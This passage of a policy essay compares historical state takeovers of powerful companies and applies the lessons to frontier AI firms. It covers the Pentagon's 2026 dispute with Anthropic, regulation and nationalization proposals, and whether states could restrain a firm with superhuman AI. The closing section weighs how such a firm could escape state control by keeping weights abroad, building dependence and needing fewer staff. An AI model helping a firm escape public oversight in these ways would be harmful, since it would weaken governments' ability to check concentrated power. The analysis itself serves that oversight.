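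The state owned most of Rosneft, so the public had a claim to its profits. But control passed to a small circle around the president that neither parliament nor the courts could restrain. Yukos therefore falls between the two categories. The takeover of NTV fits the second much better, because the government gained little or no public revenue and viewers lost a critical channel. At Ant, regulators acquired powers that central banks normally have over large lenders, though Ma's fall was also a warning to other businessmen not to criticize the government.

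The Russian sociologist Vadim Volkov compared Yukos with Standard Oil in a 2008 article. Both companies grew by rough methods while the law was weak, and both then faced a strengthening state. Theodore Roosevelt also chose which companies to prosecute, so selective prosecution alone does not distinguish the cases. But Standard's shareholders kept their property, and no government company received its refineries. The Supreme Court also had to explain which conduct was illegal and could apply the same rule to the next company, whereas Russian owners could learn from the Yukos case only that opposing Putin was dangerous.

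### What it cost

Yukos was an efficient company when the state took it over. According to Treisman, output rose by 62 per cent between 1999 and 2003 at the three oil companies that oligarchs had acquired through loans for shares, and by 15 per cent at three state-owned ones. In the first ten months of 2003, Yukos invested more in its oilfields than any other Russian company. Growth in Russian oil output fell from about 9 per cent in 2004 to between 2 and 3 per cent in 2005. The Yukos affair was one reason, but the government had also raised taxes on oil exports and the companies had used up the easy gains from repairing Soviet wells.

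Foreign investment in Russia nevertheless grew rapidly until 2008, because oil was expensive and large foreign companies could negotiate directly with the Kremlin. Smaller Russian firms had less protection. In a book on Russia and Ukraine, the political scientist Stanislav Markus argues that tax inspectors, police and other state agents threatened property there more than the ruler did. Officials preyed on companies before Putin, but the Yukos case showed them that they could use a tax claim and an arrest to transfer a company to new owners, and that Russian courts would allow it.

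In China, Alibaba's shares lost more than three-quarters of their value between October 2020 and October 2022. A slowing economy and the threat that American exchanges would expel Chinese companies also contributed to the fall. The government later tried to restore confidence, and in February 2025 Ma sat in the front row when President Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs.

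## Which political conditions made these cases possible

Several successful attempts to take power back from a company followed a failed one. Parliament rejected Fox's India Bill seventy-five years before it ended the East India Company's rule. Ohio failed to control Standard Oil before the federal government succeeded. The Justice Department settled with AT&T on mild terms in 1956 and on much harsher ones in 1982. The failures are useful because we can't tell from the successes alone whether the conditions they share contributed to the outcome.

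Seven conditions may have helped make these cases possible: a crisis or scandal that discredits the company, a law that already lets the state act, powerful allies who stand to gain, someone else to run the business, owners and assets within reach of the state's police and courts, payment to the owners, and no foreign government willing to protect the company.

In the table, "partly" means that a condition held for only some of the business or was in dispute. Owners count as paid if they received money or kept their shares, or would have done so if the attempt had succeeded. Every entry is a judgement, and a historian could reasonably change several of them.

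| Case | Crisis or scandal | Existing law | Allies who gain | Substitute operator | Within reach | Owners paid | No foreign patron | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second Bank, 1832–36 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Success |
| East India Company, 1858 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Success |
| Standard Oil, federal suit, 1906–11 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Success |
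| American railroads, 1917 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Success |
| Mexican oil, 1938 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Success |
| IG Farben, 1945–52 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Success |
| Zaibatsu families, 1945–49 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Success |
| Saudi oil, 1973–80 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Success |
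| Bell System, 1974–84 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Success |
| Yukos, 2003–07 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Success |
| Fox's India Bill, 1783 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Failure |
| Standard Oil, Ohio's suits, 1890s | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Failure |
| Bell System, 1949–56 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Failure |
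| Iranian oil, 1951–53 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Failure |
| Steel seizure, 1952 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Failure |
| Japan's Deconcentration Law, 1948 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Failure |
| Microsoft split, 2000–01 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Failure |

### A crisis or scandal

Seven of the ten successes followed a crisis or scandal. In the podcast interview *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (Democracy Paradox, 2026), the Oxford political scientist Pepper Culpepper explains how a scandal can lead to reform. Many voters already distrust large companies but usually focus on other issues, such as taxes or immigration. A scandal draws their attention to companies for a while, and reformers can then pass measures they have supported for years. This fits the 1858 case well, since critics had attacked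 the East India Company's double government long before the rising.

States have sometimes acted without a major scandal. Jackson vetoed the Second Bank's charter when the Bank was well run and the economy was sound, and the slump that discredited Biddle came afterwards. Neither the Bell System nor Aramco had suffered a comparable disgrace. Scandals also often don't change who owns a company. *Billionaire Backlash*, by Culpepper and Taeku Lee, draws on scandals at companies including Samsung and Goldman Sachs, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. The Samsung affair helped bring down a South Korean president, but the founding family kept control of the company.

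A crisis seems mainly to affect how quickly a state acts. During a war, Parliament replaced the East India Company less than six months after Palmerston introduced his bill. The Bell lawsuit took more than seven years to reach a settlement.

### A law that already exists

Every successful government had a law to act under, but some wrote one for the purpose, as the occupiers of Germany did with Law No. 9. A government needs an existing law only if a court can stop it and the legislature will not help, as Truman found when the Supreme Court ruled against him and Congress did nothing.

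A law also has little effect if officials do not want to apply it, as with the Sherman Act under McKinley. A more recent example is the Robinson–Patman Act of 1936, which protects small shops from the discounts that suppliers give to large chains. *The Political Economy of the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement* (Lancieri, Posner and Zingales, 2022) reports that federal agencies issued 758 orders under the act between 1960 and 1972 and almost none in recent decades. Official bodies and others recommended repealing or overhauling it at least four times, but Congress never did.

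### Allies who gain

State bankers wanted the Second Bank's deposits, MCI wanted AT&T's customers, and Rosneft wanted Yukos's wells. The law professor Herbert Hovenkamp argues that groups like these have influenced American competition law more visibly than big business has. Farmers angry at the railroads strongly supported the Sherman Act. The Robinson–Patman Act began as a draft by the lawyer of a wholesale grocers' association, which wanted protection from cheaper rivals. Hovenkamp's examples also show a risk of relying on such allies, since many of them wanted higher prices.

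Fox lost partly because only his own party stood to gain from the posts in India. Japan's Deconcentration Law had few influential supporters once Washington wanted Japanese industry to recover. In 1956 other equipment makers would have gained from breaking up Western Electric, but they had much less influence than the Defense Department, which opposed the breakup.

This is still weak evidence that states need allies to win. Almost any transfer of power benefits somebody, so a historian who knows that the state won can usually find an ally who helped. The identity of the allies is better evidence of where the power goes afterwards. State banks, for example, gained from Jackson's victory.

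### Somebody to run the business

In most of the successes, the company's own staff kept working under new owners or new orders. Governments rarely had a replacement workforce, so they needed employees to stay. Iran could not quickly replace the British staff who left, whereas Mexico had time to learn to run the industry because it used much of its oil at home.

The Second Bank is the exception because the government removed it without replacing its most important function. A state can do this if it is willing to lose the service or does not realize what it is losing. Jackson accepted losing the Bank's restraint on credit, which many voters disliked anyway, whereas Iran depended on its oil revenue.

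### Reach, and foreign protection

Standard Oil is the best case for comparing state and federal power, because Ohio and the federal government pursued the company for similar conduct. Ohio won in court but failed to curb Standard, which could move its legal home to New Jersey. To escape federal law in the same way, Standard would have had to leave the United States and give up its main market.

Oil-producing countries could seize the wells, but they did not control the tankers or the customers. BP could keep Iranian oil off the market after Iran took its property in 1951, but it could not do this to Libya twenty years later. Britain was still BP's home government, but it had fewer ways to punish Libya than it had had with Iran. There were also more buyers for the oil by then, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to Britain's weakness and how much to the oil market.

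Domestic companies seldom have a foreign government to protect them, but part of their own government can do so, as the Defense Department did for AT&T in 1956.

### Payment

In seven of the ten successes, the owners kept shares or received fair payment, which gave them less reason to resist. The East India Company's shareholders had a guaranteed dividend, and Aramco's former owners went on selling its oil. Generous terms were not necessary, since the zaibatsu families and the owners of Yukos lost nearly everything and could not stop it. They were not enough to ensure success either, since the plans in five of the seven failures would have let the owners keep their property.

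Payment seems to matter more for what happens after the transfer. Yukos's former shareholders are still pursuing Russian assets through foreign courts two decades later. A state that pays avoids this, but somebody has to fund the compensation, as Indian taxpayers did for the East India Company.

### What the comparison can settle

A state seems to need reach and a substitute operator to keep the business working, though partial reach was enough for Mexico and Saudi Arabia. It also seems to need a legal basis wherever courts are independent. The failures are better evidence for this than the number of "yes" entries in the table. Ohio lacked reach, Iran lacked a substitute operator, and Truman lacked a statute.

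A crisis usually speeds things up, and payment makes the result easier to defend. Neither is necessary, because some states succeeded without them.

The role of allies and foreign protectors is harder to judge. Iran lacked an operator and a settlement with the owners, and it also faced two hostile powers, so its failure does not show which of these mattered most. Entries such as "partly" for Mexico's foreign protector also rely on hindsight, since we know Roosevelt held back. Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, so seventeen cases are far too few to show which combinations matter.

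All seven conditions were at least partly present in the Microsoft case, but it still failed, partly because a new administration stopped asking for a breakup. Washington also lost interest in breaking up Japanese companies. By contrast, the Standard Oil suit continued after Roosevelt left office, and the Bell suit began under Ford and ended under Reagan. Persistence may therefore be an eighth condition, especially for slow methods such as lawsuits, though a condition added to explain the cases that the others don't deserves less confidence.

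### Lindblom: why governments hold back

*Politics and Markets* (1977), by the American political scientist Charles Lindblom, gives a general reason why governments give up. In a market economy, private companies decide how much to invest and how many people to employ. Voters blame the government if jobs disappear, but officials cannot order companies to invest, so they have to offer inducements. A reform that frightens investors therefore hurts the government, even if no company organizes against it. Lindblom called this the "privileged position" of business. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* illustrates it with Elon Musk's dealings with the government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla built a factory.

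Lindblom's argument explains well why the occupiers of Germany and Japan held back despite their legal power, but business loses more often than it predicts. According to American Affairs, the political scientist Mark Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, had taken a position. He found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. This does not refute Lindblom, since companies may never need to lobby on the questions that governments are too nervous to raise.

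A better objection is that companies also depend on governments, and the balance differs between companies. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, cites research on Hungary, whose growth relied on German carmakers. Viktor Orbán's government made deals with the carmakers but imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks and tried to return banking to national ownership. Like the foreign banks, the Second Bank was in a weak position, since it needed a charter more than Jackson needed the Bank. Lindblom's argument therefore applies best to companies that can leave or whose work nobody else can do.

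### Culpepper: attention and quiet politics

Culpepper (2011) argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* that business usually wins when few voters are watching. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in several countries and traced managers' influence to their lobbying capacity and to legislators' deference, not to campaign donations. Once an issue attracts wide attention, politicians have more reason to follow voters than industry experts.

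The two AT&T cases partly fit this account, since the company got mild terms in private talks and much harsher ones after a trial in open court. But the case that went to trial had little popular support, and AT&T had more reason to fear the judge than the voters. Public scrutiny by a judge, like attention from voters, makes private bargains harder.

Companies can also influence how much attention an issue receives. The Danish research centre FAOS (2021) summarizes studies that found salience to be "socially constructed" and described business strategies for keeping politics quiet. Culpepper agrees that context matters but argues that voters in most places care about some subjects, such as immigration and income tax, whatever companies do. In a review of *Billionaire Backlash*, the media scholar Dave Karpf raises the more serious difficulty that scandals reach the public through independent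 news organizations, which billionaires have been buying. In the interview, Culpepper calls this "a hard problem" and says he and Lee have only some suggestions for it.

Public attention does not always help the state. Fox's India Bill and the steel seizure were among the most public quarrels of their time, and the government lost both. Popular anger can also serve a ruler's private ends, as it did in Russia, where most people believed the oligarchs had stolen their fortunes.

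### Lancieri, Posner and Zingales: why the laws went unused

Lancieri and colleagues ask why American officials largely stopped using antitrust laws that Congress had left in place. The Justice Department brought at least 221 cases over monopolization and related practices between 1955 and 1979, but 22 from 1980 to 1997.

Voters do not seem to have asked for weaker antitrust enforcement. The share of Americans who agreed that many of the largest companies ought to be broken up rose from 38 per cent in 1959 to 53 per cent in 1981. Lancieri and colleagues read every presidential platform of the two main parties since 1932. The only hostile references to antitrust were promises to relax it for health care, in the Republican platforms of 1992 and 1996, and the party lost both elections. Reagan's advisers considered repealing the main law against mergers but never asked Congress to do it.

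Officials and judges made most of the changes where few people would notice. The antitrust agencies' budgets fell sharply under Reagan. In 1989 Congress gave them income from fees on merger filings, but within a few years it cut their ordinary funding and made them rely on the fees. Supreme Court justices cast 41 per cent of their votes in favour of business before 1975 and 59 per cent afterwards. David Souter assured senators that he valued small business, then voted against enforcement in 20 of his 23 antitrust cases.

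Lancieri and colleagues conclude that big business was behind the change. Its profits had fallen in the early 1970s, foreign competitors were gaining ground, and the government was trying to break up both IBM and AT&T. If this is right, an attempt at a breakup can make the next one harder by giving other large companies a reason to organize.

The evidence about voters is much stronger than the evidence about business influence. The antitrust scholar Jonathan Baker objects that nothing directly connects lobbying with the agencies' decisions, and that the theory ignores workers, farmers and consumers, who were also organized. He thinks that these groups and business had informally agreed on competition as a way to share economic growth, and that a more conservative coalition later interpreted the bargain differently. The legal scholar Eleanor Fox accepts that corporations had deep influence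 but disputes that judges and regulators misled the public about their intentions. Eric Posner replied that none of the critics had challenged the central claim that big business funded and promoted scepticism about antitrust. That establishes that companies tried to change the law, but not how far they succeeded.

The breakup of the Bell System fits awkwardly with this account, because ideas seem to have mattered at least in that case. Baxter refused to enforce some antitrust rules he disagreed with, yet he broke up AT&T, one of the largest companies in the country, in the middle of the decline because his economic theory supported it.

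### Why the famous cases mislead

Historians write more about companies that lost their power than about companies that governments did not dare to challenge. Because of this selection bias, the ten successes among the seventeen attempts in the table do not give a success rate for governments in general. The occupiers of Germany and Japan, for example, left most of the companies on their lists alone. Statistical work on oil, such as Mahdavi's, avoids part of the problem by including countries that did not nationalize their oil industries.

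Selection bias also makes conditions look more powerful than they are. Suppose a hundred large companies are caught in scandals and the state takes power back from five of them. If historians write only about those five, readers may conclude that scandals bring companies down, even though the other ninety-five scandals did not. But one success without a scandal is enough to prove that a scandal is not necessary, however historians chose their cases.

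Court records have the same weakness. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein pointed out that the two sides in a dispute usually settle if they agree on who would win, so most cases that go to trial are uncertain ones. If judges become more hostile to breakups, government lawyers will bring only their strongest cases, and their success rate may hardly change even though the law protects many more companies. Lancieri and colleagues cite a review of 222 American antitrust cases that courts decided under the rule of reason, in which the plaintiffs lost 221. Plaintiffs who chose their cases carefully should have done better, so they either misjudged the courts badly or had other reasons to sue. Few of these lawsuits sought to break up a company, but they show how unusual the victory over Standard Oil was.

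Some of the missing cases were victories for the state. When a company gives way early to a credible threat, there is no seizure or trial for historians to study. Most of the oligarchs who accepted Putin's terms in 2000 kept their companies, and few people outside Russia have heard of them. Foreign oil companies often accepted higher taxes because they feared expropriation.

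## Which of these instruments a government can use on an AI company

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell to governments, need chips whose export governments control, and must obey competition and emergency laws, but they have no charter that a government could let expire.

A government might want a company's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. It might also want the chips, or the staff who know how to build the next model. Or it might want only to make certain decisions, such as whether the company may release a model. The table shows what each instrument could obtain under American law, since most frontier companies are American.

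| Instrument | Form it could take | What the government could gain | What it could not gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a charter | Lawsuit or conditions from the state of incorporation | Changes in how the company governs itself | Weights, chips or staff |
| Withdrawing public business | Cancelled contracts; a ban on the product in government work | Independence from the supplier | The technology |
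| Breakup | Antitrust lawsuit | Separate owners for parts of the business | Control of the models, or a quick result |
| Emergency orders | Defense Production Act | First place in the queue for the company's services | New managers; perhaps not a retrained model |
| Export controls | Licences for chips, and possibly weights | A say over foreign customers | Anything the company uses at home |
| Buying shares | Negotiated purchase | Profits, and votes if the shares carry them | Staff who resign |
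| Expropriation | Act of Congress, with compensation | Weights, code, and the right to appoint managers | Staff who resign; chips the company rents |
| Coercing the owners | Selective prosecution or retaliation | The founders' submission | Anything an independent court blocks |

State governments have some power over a company's legal form. In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions that OpenAI had to meet to reorganize its business. They could do this because OpenAI had begun as a charity, and state law protects a charity's assets. They would have much less power over a company that had always been a business, and such a company could reincorporate in another state, as Standard Oil did.

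A court would have to find an illegal monopoly before ordering a breakup, and the judges in the Google cases found one and still refused to order a breakup. Breaking up an AI company would also differ from breaking up an oil company, because a judge could give every successor a full copy of the weights. That might increase competition, but more companies would then hold a dangerous model.

### The Pentagon's demand

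In 2026 the American government threatened Anthropic, a frontier AI company, with an emergency order and then stopped doing business with it. Military and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the Department used the model.

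In the autumn of 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not foresee the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Department, the Department's contractors and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February, pointing out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

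On 27 February Trump wrote that he would not let a company dictate how the military fights, and told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that defense contractors could do no business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. He formally labeled the company a risk on 3 March. Three days later the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, so for up to six months the Department could keep using a supplier it had called a risk.

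### Two lawsuits and two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws that define a supply chain risk differently. Challenges under each go to a different court, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the company presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

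On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The judge held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect. It had also kept negotiating after imposing the label, telling Anthropic "we are very close here". The judge added that the Department could choose any AI supplier it wanted.

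The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its motive did not matter. Although Anthropic had no hidden switch for turning Claude off, it shaped the behaviour of each new version in training, and the Department could not keep using old versions indefinitely. The majority also found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

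Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered sabotage and deceit, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts can both be right about the definitions, because they were applying different laws. They disagree more sharply about why the government acted. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases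 since 2018.

For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. An injunction from the California court still blocks the broader label, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

### What the Pentagon gained

The Department dropped Anthropic as a supplier but did not get Claude on its own terms. Anthropic had many other customers, unlike the Second Bank when Jackson removed the government's deposits. Amodei (2026) told those customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal label did not affect the vast majority of them. Hegseth's ban on defense contractors doing any business with Anthropic could have done much more damage, but the California judge blocked it.

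The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the best case for the government. It argues that officials who answer to the president and the public must decide how to fight wars, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. But Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and a company that refuses a customer's terms is not dictating to that customer if others will sell to it. The argument would be much stronger if a single company had a model that no competitor could match.

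Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act. The two restrictions were only contractual, so an order under the Act setting them aside might have given the Department what it wanted from the model it already had, if the courts had allowed it. Making Anthropic train a different model would have been harder, because its engineers would have had to cooperate.

### Powers that bind and promises that do not

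The European Commission has had binding powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2026 under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents, test a model, fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. But the Commission cannot stop an American company from training a model in the United States or make the company hand over the weights. The company could also leave Europe, though it would lose its European income.

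The American government has no comparable general power. In September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its promises would be enough to endanger the public.

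Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a pace of development matched to safety. Authorities could stop a company from training a dangerous model, using it internally or releasing it, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). According to The Decoder, Amodei had already asked in June for an agency that could block or withdraw models, similar to the one that inspects aircraft.

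A power to block training would let the state make the most important decision before there were any weights to seize. The state also would not have to find a substitute operator, since stopping a project takes far fewer people than running one, but it would still need inspectors who understood the work. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the proposal but doubts that tests and audits would be effective, because a company could game its risk reports. He adds that the evaluators now inside the companies have less access than employees do.

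Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks and is testing a fourteen-day waiting period. No law required either step, and the company could reverse both. Congress may soon take more interest, since Democrats will control both chambers from January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill.

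### Shares in the companies, or the companies themselves

In August 2025 the Trump administration put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel in return for about a tenth of its shares, but no board seat. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of each large AI company. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) cites reports that by June 2026 senior officials had held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or splitting profits.

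Sanders argues that workers may lose their jobs to AI, so the public should share the profits and have a direct say in the technology's future. A stake without votes would raise money but give the public no say in the company's decisions, and a tax could raise the same money. Only the direct say requires ownership with votes, though a law like the one Amodei proposes could provide part of that say.

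Thierer opposes both outright ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalization, and "soft" nationalization, meaning government stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, whereas a government that owned stakes would have to pick firms and technical approaches. The jump in patents after the breakup of the Bell System supports his case for competition, but it is weaker evidence against a temporary takeover in an emergency, when a government may care more about safety than about variety.

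The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *America Doesn't Need a New East India Company* (2026) objects to a government being both regulator and shareholder. Managers want to please a shareholder that also regulates them, so the state has influence even if its shares carry no votes, and it has a reason to favour its own company over rivals. The East India Company is a fair example, since its loans to the government gave ministers a reason to leave it alone. But the British government eventually solved the problem by taking over the Company's rule in India entirely, so the example is better evidence against part-ownership than against full nationalization.

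Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, suspects that AI companies want the state involved to protect themselves. He told CNBC that many of his clients would sue Anthropic and OpenAI unless the government nationalized them, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026). His suspicion does not fit Amodei's proposal, which would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obeyed the new rules. Neither Amodei nor OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has asked for nationalization.

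Italy's Five Star Movement wants state-run AI so that large technology companies cannot influence public institutions. Italy has no frontier AI company to seize, so it would have to build or buy models.

### If the staff leave

In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. A government that took over such a company would also have the legal power to appoint managers, but employees might threaten to leave in the same way.

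The American government could not force researchers to stay at a seized AI company, and competitors would be eager to hire them. Some would object on principle. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, even though Anthropic was their competitor. Most workers stayed at plants seized during the Second World War, but they kept the same jobs and managers and supported the war. The government might keep many AI researchers too if it convinced them that there was a real emergency.

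If the researchers left, the government could still run the existing model for as long as it had the chips, but it would have nobody to develop the next one.

To run the company, a state would need its weights, code and training data, as well as the data centres, many of which belong to cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. It would have to match salaries far above government pay, and it would lose many foreign researchers if it required security clearances. Buying the company in stages, as Saudi Arabia bought Aramco, would give managers and staff more reason to stay. A state could also own the laboratory and pay a company to run it, as the United States did when the Bell System ran Sandia.

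A government that only wanted to shut the company down would need none of this. But it would have to find every copy of the weights, and the researchers could start again at another company or abroad.

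## Whether the conditions would hold against a firm with superhuman AI

In 2026 the Pentagon could do without Anthropic because other companies sold similar models, and Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it had other customers. That balance might not last if AI becomes superhuman, meaning that it outperforms the best human experts in most work that matters to power, including research, persuasion, law and cyber operations. The best models of late 2026 beat experts at some of this work, but several companies make such models and none is far ahead. A state would face a harder problem if one firm had superhuman AI and a lasting lead over everyone else.

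### The optimistic argument

The historian William Dalrymple, who has written four books about the East India Company, makes the clearest case for optimism. "States can master corporations," he wrote in a 2026 New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted. By 1803 the Company had about 200,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army, and about 40 per cent of members of Parliament owned its shares. Parliament still took control of it. Today's technology companies have no armies, and Dalrymple thinks governments already have the means to control them and lack only the courage.

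He is less cheerful than this sounds. He points out that Parliament needed 85 years and a bloody rising, and he warns that the chance to undo such power closes quickly. He was also writing about companies such as SpaceX and Nvidia as they are now. His argument would cover a firm with superhuman AI only if five premises held:

- The firm depends on things that the state controls.
- The state can do without the firm or replace it.
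- Officials can see what the firm is doing.
- Voters and politicians can unite against the firm even if it tries to talk them out of it.
- The state has time to act.

### Electricity, chips and staff

A government can cut off an AI model's electricity without understanding the model. Texas used a mild form of this power in August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's main power grid. According to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the grid's operator, ERCOT, stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more on the same day. In September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres.

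Abbott had welcomed the industry, and Webb (2026), in *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*, called the order a "striking reversal" by a governor seeking re-election. Abbott did not need a new law or a lawsuit. A 2025 state law already required large electricity users to disclose information and accept cuts in their supply, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

The order appeared to hold up a great deal of construction. Companies had requested 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of it for data centres, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). The Texas grid has never supplied much more than 90 gigawatts at once. But the chair of the state's utility commission thought that much of the requested demand would never arrive.

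The order also restricted only growth. It did not automatically affect data centres already running or sites outside ERCOT's grid (Bavto, 2026, *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT*). Many of the projects going ahead have their own power supply (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*), so ERCOT has less control over them. The environmental agency resumed issuing permits in mid-November, but as of 28 November nobody had announced an end to the pause on grid connections.

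A limit on growth matters a great deal to the AI companies of late 2026, because each generation of models has generally needed more chips and electricity than the last. It might matter less to a firm with a lasting lead. If that firm's existing data centres could already do superhuman research, persuasion and hacking, a government would have to shut down running machines to restrain it.

A state could still use physical force against a firm with superhuman AI, since force works on a data centre whatever software it runs. Police could disconnect one far more easily than Parliament could have fought the East India Company's army. But the firm could keep copies of its weights abroad, and hospitals, banks and government offices might depend on its services by the time the state acted. Similar dependence restrained even the Allied occupiers of Germany and Japan.

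Companies also depend on their staff, who can leak documents, testify or refuse to work. As AI models take over more of the research, a firm will need fewer people, and the state will have fewer potential allies inside it.

### Doing without the firm, or replacing it

In late 2026, governments can replace any single AI company fairly easily. They can buy from a competitor, or download an open model and run it on their own chips without any company's permission. Open models trail the best commercial ones but are good enough for much office work.

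Ukraine's dependence on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, shows how a company can constrain a state that has no substitute for its service. After Russian strikes destroyed Ukraine's ground networks in 2022, Starlink connected its drones, artillery and front-line units. That year SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, declined to provide coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea, reportedly frustrating an attack by Ukrainian naval drones. Ukraine had no authority over SpaceX because it was an American company. Dalrymple compares Musk's decision to the East India Company's directors deciding on war and peace from their London office.

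China is building its own satellite networks, one of them run by a state enterprise, to avoid this kind of dependence. The plans call for more than 27,000 satellites, while SpaceX already has over 10,000 in orbit. China can afford these networks but will need years to launch them, so a state has to start building a substitute well before it needs one.

If one firm had a lasting lead in AI, every substitute would be worse. This would matter little for work such as translating documents, where last year's model would do, but much more in a contest. A government that defended its networks with the second-best model could lose to an attacker with the best one, and the same might be true in a lawsuit or an election.

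A state might avoid this by having equally good AI. It could build its own, or require the firm to hand over each new model as soon as it was ready. Officials could then check the firm's claims, defend their networks and prepare lawsuits faster. Government lawyers have fewer resources than those of the technology companies, so AI that did good legal work cheaply would help the government more. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay in a law journal, describes government lawyers as "hopelessly outgunned", but that overstates the problem, since they proved illegal monopolies against Microsoft and, twice, against Google.

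Most governments are not close to having equal AI of their own. In 2022, industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. A government that relied on the firm's models could not be sure of getting the best one, because the firm could sell it an older model and keep the newest for itself. A law requiring equal access would therefore have to be in force before the firm pulled ahead.

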